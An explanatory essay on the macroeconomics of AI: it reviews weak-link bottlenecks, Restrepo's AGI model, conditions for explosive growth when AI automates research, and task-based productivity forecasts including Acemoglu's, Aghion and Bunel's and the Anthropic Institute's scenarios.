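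The estimates all put the elasticity (σ) below one, which rules out unlimited gains from automating only some of the tasks. But they don't narrow it much further, so the size of the gain remains uncertain. Under the formula, automating cognitive work raises output by 19 percent if σ = 0.3 and by about 160 percent if σ = 0.7.

Computers provide a more direct test. They have become vastly more powerful since the 1970s and spread into nearly every kind of work. But the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Taking on new tasks should have raised that share, so falling computer prices must have more than offset this effect, as one would expect with σ well below one. This is good evidence about computers that need people to direct them, but weaker evidence about AI that can do the directing.

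Something similar happens within a single job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and automating it can make the others more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job.

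### Can production reorganise around cheap tasks?

Critics of the weak-links view mostly accept that σ is low. They doubt that the weak links will stay where they are.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in fixed proportion. In practice, inventors gain most from improving bottleneck tasks, the ones that hold back all the others, so one would expect research to concentrate there. The model also makes a person and a machine perfect substitutes within each task. But if they work together on a bottleneck task, better machines make the person more productive at it. Coey grants that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

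Jones and Tonetti allow for a kind of reorganisation. They define tasks broadly enough that each has always existed, such as tilling the soil, and treat the ox, the plough and the GPS-guided tractor as new procedures for the same task. Hardly any task defined this way is dispensable, so σ is low almost by definition, and reorganising production appears in their model as a rise in f. Low estimates of σ therefore don't show how quickly firms will find ways around a bottleneck.

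The blogger Bayesian Investor traces the whole disagreement to this point. Once the weak links are no longer human labour, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks, σ, stops mattering. The formula supports this, because at any σ above zero the gain grows without limit as s approaches 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to break that trend around 2030. He forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

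The case for a break is much stronger for cognitive work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies on the fact that AI can complete rapidly longer computer tasks, and assumes that robots will follow the same pattern. If they don't, the economy could long remain in the situation described in the table's second row, where cognitive work is nearly free and electricians are scarce.

Even then, slow aggregate growth might be a poor measure of living standards. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease is compatible with large gains in living standards, and that the important question is how much AI improves each industry. If medical advice, legal help and tuition cost almost nothing, people's lives could be very different, even if measured growth soon returned to 2 percent.

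### Services that people want from people

Some tasks might stay human because buyers insist that people do them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of sprinters, whom a faster machine can't replace because spectators pay to see human effort. Jones likewise suggests that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people.

How far this would restrain growth again depends on σ, this time between human services and everything else households buy. Suppose a tenth of spending goes to things that are worthless unless a person provides them, and machines make the rest free. Under the formula, consumption then rises 2.7-fold if σ = 0.3, tenfold if σ = 0.5, and without limit if σ is one or more. The first two figures would be higher if people left other jobs to provide more of these services.

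Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a dislike of AI-made goods would prevent explosive growth. They suspect that people who raise this objection have not fully imagined AI that can flexibly replace human labour. Their argument is persuasive for tax returns but less so for football. There is little evidence for most personal services, because buyers have rarely been able to choose an equally good machine. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment, where a human presence may matter more than in manufacturing.

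### Restrepo's argument that we won't be missed

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reverses the weak-links argument. The model assumes that computing power grows without limit and that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work through computer-controlled machines.

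Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand if output is to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Producing energy, growing food and advancing science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

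The main result is that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people kept some of it, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until it exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Firms would then automate it. People might keep some supplementary work indefinitely, because its price never rises enough to justify using computers.

After that, output is the sum of what computing power contributes and what people contribute, and growth comes to depend on computing power alone. Workers can earn no more than it would cost to replace them with computers. If that cost is $40,000 a year for an accountant, accountants earn at most $40,000, however rich the economy becomes, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output grows only as fast as computing power does, so growth is not necessarily explosive.

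Total wages, however, do not fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AI and produce as they did before. Since they could earn their old wages there, the market must pay them at least as much. The proof assumes that the zone does not have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Thompson and colleagues add that the proof starts from an economy with no automation, so it does not guarantee that workers gain from here on.

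The end state may be far away. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18. Matching the brains of 8 billion people would take 13 to 23 doublings of computing capacity.

Restrepo's conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that all work can be automated. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds such physical bottlenecks to the model. People can keep bottleneck work that is merely very expensive to automate if computing power has a ceiling. If computing power grows without limit, they may keep such work for a long time, but they can permanently keep only work that is impossible to automate at any price.

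*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the work left to people will instead be checking what machines produce. It argues that people will still be needed because someone has to set the goals, verify the results and accept liability when things go wrong. But if AI can verify results at a finite cost, Restrepo's argument applies to verification as well. People will keep this work only if AI cannot be made trustworthy enough to check AI, or if law and custom require a person to answer for the result.

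The example of athletes is less of a problem for Restrepo's argument than it first appears. Thompson and colleagues show that growth only requires machines to do enough tasks for output to keep rising while the others stay fixed. Sport can remain human without holding back the economy, provided that people's willingness to pay for it levels off as they get richer. The production function used earlier in this section does not allow for that, because in it the price of any task in fixed supply keeps rising with output, even when σ is above one. Every task is therefore a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. Whether human services are supplementary depends on what very rich people would want, and the spending patterns that Thompson and colleagues cite suggest that at least some of those services could become more important as people get richer.

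## When AI does the research

Restrepo counts advancing science as bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing. So far it has expanded mainly because rich countries put more people into research. If AI could do research, an economy could use the output from earlier research to buy more of it, and growth might lead to more growth. One model of this loop reaches a singularity within six years, while in another, growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

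### The equation for new ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into it:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is TFP, which here stands for the stock of useful ideas, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and accounts for duplicated work, since two teams pursuing the same idea find less than twice as much as one. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as A rises, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Charles Jones introduced this theory, called semi-endogenous growth, in 1995. In it, research drives growth, but growth lasts only while research effort keeps increasing.

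With λ set to 1, growth is steady when research effort grows β times as fast as A, so β can be measured as the ratio of the two growth rates. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, so β for chips is around 0.2.

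For the US economy as a whole, they put β at about 3.1. Each doubling of TFP then requires 8.6 times the research effort to keep growth from slowing. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, TFP grows by 1.3 percent a year. For chips, each doubling requires only 15 percent more research effort.

### When the loop feeds itself

Research is limited by the number of people who can do it, and a richer economy does not automatically have more people, but it can buy more computers. Once AI does part of the research, higher output pays for more AI labour, and the resulting discoveries raise output again. Discoveries that improve chips and software strengthen this loop because each dollar then buys more AI labour.

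Davidson and colleagues derive the condition under which this feedback outruns diminishing returns:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The four f terms are the shares of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services (fY), software research (fS), hardware research (fH) and all other research (fA). Each kind of research has its own β. The capital share is α, so the labour share is 1 − α.

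To see where the condition comes from, suppose the AI workforce, counted in human equivalents, grows by 1 percent. Software research effort rises by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS/βS percent more efficient. By the same reasoning, chips improve by fH/βH percent. Output rises by fY percent because AI also makes goods, and general research adds fA/βA percent to TFP. The TFP gain is divided by 1 − α because it raises output by more than fA/βA percent, since higher output also pays for more ordinary capital.

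The size of the AI workforce is software efficiency times computing per dollar times spending on computing, and that spending grows with output. The four percentages therefore add up to the next percentage rise in the AI workforce. If they total more than 1 percent, each rise is larger than the one before and growth is hyperbolic, while a total below 1 percent makes the rises shrink toward zero.

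With βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and a labour share of about 0.6, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Goods and all three kinds of research | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% |

Automating general research alone would never be enough, since its term can't exceed 0.54. The low thresholds come mostly from hardware, which has a weight of 5 out of a total of about 7.5. Its weight is high because chips improved enormously over half a century with a fairly modest increase in research. If returns to future chip research diminished as steeply as those assumed for software (βH = 1), the threshold for automation everywhere would be 28 percent. If software and hardware research both had the economy-wide β of 3.1, the threshold would be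 46 percent.

The six-year result comes from what Davidson and colleagues describe as a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors. With the values above, software contributes 1 and everything else 0.33, so the total is 1.33. The margin is fairly narrow. If βS were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion.

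Even a singularity of this kind would take a while to raise household consumption much. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in making goods, a thousandfold increase in the AI workforce directly raises output by a factor of only 1.4. Once general research has raised productivity and ordinary capital has caught up, the factor is about 1.7, and a millionfold increase roughly triples output. The AI workforce and output both eventually become infinite in the equations, but AI research could speed up by several orders of magnitude before consumption grew remarkably fast. Meanwhile, some output would go to chips and electricity for AI researchers instead of to consumption.

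### Weak links in the laboratory

The condition treats each f as a fixed number, which is appropriate if the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is 1. Research may also have weak links. A chemist who can do calculations instantly still has to wait for the reaction, and Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly while people decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

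When σ is below one, the effect of adding AI labour depends on AI's share of research costs, which shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant. Suppose AI does half the research tasks and accounts for half the costs, with σ at 0.5. If the AI workforce grows a hundredfold without taking over new tasks, its share of costs falls to 1 percent, and further growth adds almost nothing to research output.

New automation can prevent this. To keep its half of the costs through that hundredfold expansion, AI would have to be doing 91 percent of the tasks by the end, or 96 percent if σ is 0.3. After a millionfold expansion at σ = 0.5, the figure would be 99.9 percent. This explains why Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances sufficiently fast. On a path to a singularity, "sufficiently fast" means that AI has to take over the last human tasks at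 about the same time as growth in everything else surges.

Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, observes that many earlier inventions, such as better scientific instruments, also automated some of the tasks of creating ideas, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent. This doesn't refute the condition for explosive growth, despite its low thresholds, but it does suggest that f should be read as a share of costs, and that counting the tasks AI can do would greatly overstate it. Computers surely do more than 13 percent of research tasks if one counts the calculations that people once did by hand, but their share of US business income is about 3 percent. At σ = 1 a technology's cost share equals its share of tasks, and putting 3 percent into every term of the condition gives 0.23, far short of 1.

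Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development. Charles Jones and Tonetti note that his argument rests on cost shares, much like their own formula for infinite productivity. Applied to research, their formula implies that if AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up half of research costs, effective research effort would double at σ = 0.5 and rise by 35 percent at σ = 0.3.

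With a β of 3.1, doubling research effort raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate. If TFP was growing by 1.3 percent a year, its growth would jump to 2.6 percent and then decline as ideas became harder to find, reaching 1.7 percent after about 17 years. TFP would end up 25 percent higher than it would have been, and output about 45 percent higher. That would be a very large gain from a single technology, but it would be spread over several decades and fall far short of explosive growth.

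### Growth that explodes slowly

Jones and Tonetti build weak links into a full simulation. In their model, research spending buys the same mix of people and machines as any other spending, so the same process automates both factories and laboratories. They set σ at 0.3 and β at 3. New ideas improve machines much more than people. In the version based on the US private business sector, a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes machines 4.1 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive.

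The resulting acceleration is hard to notice. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth, which averages out to an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over forty years.

In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation starts in 2020, but the US economy has not grown at 4.2 percent per person since then. It could still join such a path, but the dates would be later.

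Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Because β is 3, 1 percent more research spending eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas. In the private business version, 1 percent more ideas raises income by about 2.9 percent once capital has adjusted, so Φ is 0.95. In the computer version, income rises by 6.2 percent, so Φ is 2.06.

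It is striking that ordinary American history comes out so close to the threshold. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth per person is

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. With n at zero, it implies that growth eventually stops. Neither would be visible for a very long time, since an economy with Φ near 1 changes speed so slowly that 0.95 and 1.05 would look alike for generations.

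The measurement behind Φ is also fragile. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the private business sector would cross the threshold if machines took over 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the rate in the simulation is 1.7 percent. That rate comes from asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

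Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) adds that their data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. In a later run of the model, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast version reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10. Small revisions to the inputs change the projected growth rate a lot once growth has begun to accelerate.

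### Six years or forty

In both models, a feedback loop can lead to infinite output. The models differ partly in how hard new ideas are to find. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas with β at 3, while Davidson and colleagues treat software and hardware as separate fields with much lower values. If β were 3.1 for every kind of research, Davidson and colleagues' simulated economy would score about 0.42 on the condition instead of 1.33, and automating software research would not produce an explosion.

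Modeling the fields separately seems more realistic, since chips improved far more easily than the rest of the economy. But most consumption comes from the rest of the economy. A model with one stock of ideas probably understates how fast AI can improve itself, and a model that starts from software may not help much in predicting how quickly houses or medical care get cheaper.

They also start at different growth rates. In the hyperbolic equation from the first section, where the growth rate is proportional to Y^p, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of p and the initial growth rate. A Φ of 2.06 corresponds to a p of roughly 0.5, so an economy that starts at 4.2 percent growth needs about 46 years, close to the forty or so in the simulation. AI trends are much faster than 4.2 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time for the price of computing implies that a dollar buys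 about 32 percent more computing each year, before counting any improvement in software. A loop that starts at such rates can reach infinity in years instead of decades.

The models differ most in how much automation they start with. The six-year simulation begins with AI doing all software research. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over the remaining tasks at a pace based on history, which starts at 4 percent a year even in their fast version. At that pace, it takes 17 years to halve the work left to people. The six years begin only once AI can run a software laboratory unaided, and anyone who expects that soon would have to reject Jones and Tonetti's slower pace.

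### The time it takes to go round

All these models treat feedback as continuous, so an improvement in AI begins to speed up research immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much the results depend on this assumption. Real feedback comes in steps, because a laboratory has to design and train a new model before that model can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time.

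Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. In continuous time, it becomes infinite after one year. If instead each new generation of AI takes a year and adds the square of current capability, capability runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and passes 3 million after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date. It would remain finite however large each step was, because only a limited number of steps fit into a given time.

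Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generations get shorter quickly enough. If each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, like the doublings in the first section. If the second, third and fourth generations take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. When infinitely many generations do fit into a finite time, even a fixed gain from each is enough to produce a singularity. Ord concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, because generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero.

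The difference between an infinite increase and a 3-million-fold increase in five years matters little for economic forecasts, because some physical limit would intervene in either case. Generation time matters more because it differs so much between kinds of research. Ord gives a range from seconds for adjusting the program that surrounds a model, to months for improving the main phase of training, to decades for replacing the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The fast loops probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Hardware, which contributes most to meeting the explosion condition, has one of the slowest loops. A threshold of 20 percent automation in chip research is less alarming if each round of improvement takes years.

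Ord sketches a plausible course for AI progress. It first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerates as machines shorten the generation time. Once the generation time reaches a floor, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off. While progress is accelerating, the data would fit a hyperbola well. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent would look like the approach to a singularity, although growth that kept rising by 10 percentage points a month would never reach one. It is impossible to determine from a finite run of data which kind of growth produced it.

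These models may be too conservative in one respect. In Davidson and colleagues' model, better software reduces the computing each AI researcher needs, so more of them can run, but none becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. However, even unlimited computing might not produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI may improve much less at work that can't be checked this way.

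### What AI researchers can do so far

AI already does parts of AI research. Ord lists cases from the past decade in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. Outside AI research, Jones and Tonetti point to AlphaFold, a specialised model that solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold.

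AI has improved quickly at coding. By May 2026, Jones had reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did better than any person had on the company's two-hour coding exam. But exam takers are given the problems, and choosing which problems to work on is one of the tasks that might stay human and limit progress on the others.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. Ord notes that these horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. The longest tasks in the version of the test that Ord discusses take a person 16 hours, so that version cannot measure longer horizons.

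Extrapolating this trend to a date when AI can do all research would be a mistake. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. It could still lack the creativity or the ability to learn from few examples that research needs.

The explosion condition depends on AI's share of the cost of software research, and none of these achievements shows what that share is. Davidson and colleagues write that AI laboratories increasingly use AI to speed up AI research. But wider use need not raise AI's share of the cost, because AI labour also gets cheaper.

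Generation times would be a more direct sign of the loop. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report them, especially for the main phase of training and for later training on checkable problems. A sustained fall in those times would show that the loop was speeding up, well before the effect appeared in GDP.

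## Estimates for the next few years built from tasks

Forecasters looking five or ten years ahead mostly leave out the research loop. They look at the work people do today, estimate how much of it AI will make cheaper and by how much, and add up the savings. Their estimates of extra TFP growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about 2. Nearly all of them use the same multiplication, so we can trace the disagreement to particular inputs.

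### From one task to the whole economy

The multiplication rests on Hulten's theorem (1978). A small percentage cost saving in one activity raises TFP by that saving times the ratio of the activity's sales to GDP. Suppose bookkeeping firms have sales worth 2 percent of GDP, and software cuts their costs by 10 percent. The economy gets the same bookkeeping as before, and people and equipment worth 0.2 percent of GDP are free to do something else, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. For a small saving, this holds for any elasticity of substitution σ, so forecasters don't have to settle how easily one task replaces another.

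Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. For work that people do, it becomes

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks affected × share of those actually done with AI × saving per task

Multiplying by labour's share of income converts a share of people's work into a share of GDP. The second number depends on what AI can do, and the third on whether firms find it worth using.

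The product is a level effect, which forecasters usually report as extra growth per year over the period they cover.

### Ten times apart

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got an estimate ten times as large as his. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the two sets of inputs side by side.

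| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

The labour share explains little of the tenfold gap. Acemoglu's draft of April 2024 also used a labour share of 57 percent, which gives a ten-year gain of 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted that figure from the draft's abstract. On a logarithmic scale, the share of tasks affected accounts for nearly half of the gap, and the share of those tasks worth doing with AI accounts for another third.

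Acemoglu's 20 percent matches an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which tasks a language model could make much faster. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks. That figure is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with wage data and finds 40 percent of labour income exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. The estimates therefore depend on how forecasters use the ratings as well as on which ratings they choose.

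Acemoglu took the share of exposed tasks worth automating from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, where it was 23 percent at current prices. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes the price of AI will stay the same for ten years. In the study's projections, the share rises to about 50 percent after a decade if costs fall by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year. Aghion and Bunel have the better argument, since computing has been getting cheaper for eighty years. Neither side has good evidence that computer vision is typical of AI in general.

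The estimates of savings come from field trials of early AI assistants. Acemoglu averaged two of them and left out a third, on programmers, because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. Acemoglu also expected savings to shrink, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while much of the remaining work depends on context.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns Acemoglu's calculation and gets a larger gain. It assumes that better AI models cut the time a task takes by a further 8 percent a year. On that assumption, people with AI are 175 percent more productive than people without it by the fifth year, which the paper uses as the average for the decade.

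The formula uses the cost saving, which is much smaller than the productivity gain when the gain is that large. Someone who becomes 27 percent more productive cuts the cost of a task by 21 percent, so treating the two as equal causes little error. But someone who becomes 175 percent more productive cuts the cost by only 64 percent. With Acemoglu's other inputs, a 64 percent saving raises TFP by 1.6 percent over ten years. Entering 175 percent as the saving would give 4.3 percent, but a cost can't fall by more than 100 percent.

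Combining the 40 percent exposure from the Penn Wharton Budget Model with Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent, and keeping Acemoglu's other two inputs, gives 2.9 percent over ten years, or about 0.3 points a year. This is within the range of 0.25 to 0.6 points that Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated in 2024 for the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's government (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), places the OECD work among the cautious projections, together with an IMF outlook from January 2026. The OECD estimate is cautious compared with talk of explosive growth, but an extra 0.6 points would be a big change if TFP would otherwise grow by about 1 percent a year.

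Aghion and Bunel's own range is wider still, from 0.07 points a year with the lowest inputs they consider plausible to 1.24 with the highest. As a check, they estimate the effect if AI repeated earlier technological booms, and get 0.8 points if it matched American computing around 2000 and 1.3 if it matched European electrification in the 1920s.

### Three scenarios from an AI company

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed model of this kind. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published it. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how large people expect AI's effects to be, and one of the model's inputs comes from records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude. But the paper states every assumption, attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and comes with an online tool in which anyone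 can change the numbers.

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent, and everyone else. AI can do only the tasks in cognitive occupations. The elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is 0.5. AI takes over work piece by piece, so a law firm may have AI review some contracts while people review the rest.

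In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's human tasks by the start of 2030, and firms use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks. AI is therefore involved in 12 percent of all human work. The saving is 0.45 in logarithms, which means that output per unit of cost rises by 57 percent, or that the cost of a piece of work falls by 36 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent,

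0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

so TFP rises by about 3 percent. The same sum for mid-2026, with 14 percent of tasks affected, AI used for 10 percent of the work in them and a saving of 0.35, gives 0.3 percent. If those readings are right, AI's whole contribution to TFP by then was too small to stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
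| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
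| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

MIT Stone Center converts the TFP gains into annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points. The modest scenario's rate, 0.12 points, is a little above Acemoglu's estimate. Korinek and colleagues say it is also of the same order as the OECD's figures, but the OECD's range starts at twice that rate. The substantial scenario's rate, 0.51 points, falls within the OECD's range.

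Even the extreme scenario stays below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Its 15.4 percent growth rate is for the final twelve months, when adoption is climbing fastest. Over the six years from 2024, GDP grows by 49 percent, or about 7 percent a year. The pace could not last in this model, because AI can affect at most the 62 percent of tasks that are cognitive.

The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. They start from the same readings in mid-2026, when their GDP paths are within a few tenths of a percent of each other. Korinek and colleagues say none of the three can be ruled out today.

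Automating a task raises TFP only by what the firm saves, but it moves the task's whole wage bill from labour to capital, even if the saving is small. In the substantial scenario, this shift takes away nearly 7 percent of labour's share. Weak links restore about 2 percent, because the tasks people keep become relatively expensive. In the extreme scenario, total labour income ends up only 0.5 percent above its no-AI path while capital income ends up 81 percent above it, so almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

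Workers also fare very differently. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages are 11.5 percent below their no-AI path, and wages in all other occupations are 34 percent above it. Former office workers cannot quickly become electricians, and almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. This unemployment also reduces output. If cognitive wages could fall instantly to whatever level kept people employed, GDP would be 36.6 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32.4 percent.

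### Where the capital comes from

GDP rises by much more than TFP in these scenarios because automated work needs machines, and building them adds to the capital stock. In the substantial scenario, TFP contributes about 3 percentage points of the 8.3 percent rise in GDP and extra capital contributes more than 5, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. If the capital stock stayed fixed, GDP would rise by only about 3 percent.

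The response depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the rental return on capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set this elasticity to 3 and also report results for other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP above the no-AI path | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
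| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

Wages depend even more than GDP on how easily machines can be built. When machines are easy to build, competition among their owners holds down the return on capital, and workers get the benefit of cheaper production. Owners get that benefit instead when machines are scarce, and the average wage can then fall below what it would have been without AI, even though the economy is richer.

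Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors finance in a world market and which takes only a year or two to build.

This is hard to accept for the larger scenarios because they require so much new capital. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of output, so the 13.8 percent larger stock in the substantial scenario means extra capital worth roughly half a year's GDP. In the extreme scenario, the extra capital is worth two years' GDP. The economy would have to build nearly all of it in the three and a half years after mid-2026, investing about 14 percent of GDP a year in the substantial scenario and more than half of GDP a year in the extreme one. By a rough calculation, the extra output from AI in those years would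 pay for only a quarter of this investment.

Foreign investors or households would have to provide the rest, and households could do so only by consuming less. Korinek and colleagues allow for foreign finance and so never divide output between consumption and investment. GDP could therefore gain 8.3 percent by 2030 with no gain in American consumption. Rapidly falling prices for computing equipment would reduce the funding needed, but the model has only one kind of capital, and its price does not fall.

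### What American adults expect

Because the inputs for 2030 are assumptions, Korinek and colleagues also asked the public. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it for the tasks it could do, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

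The easiest of the eight tasks was writing routine business emails, which 53 percent of those surveyed thought AI could already do well enough. The hardest was making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which 39 percent expected AI to do by 2030 and 40 percent said it would never do.

The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. Respondents disagreed most about the time saved. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

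Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030, so nobody had to forecast GDP. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and growth of 5.3 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the model gave GDP gains of between 3 and 19 percent.

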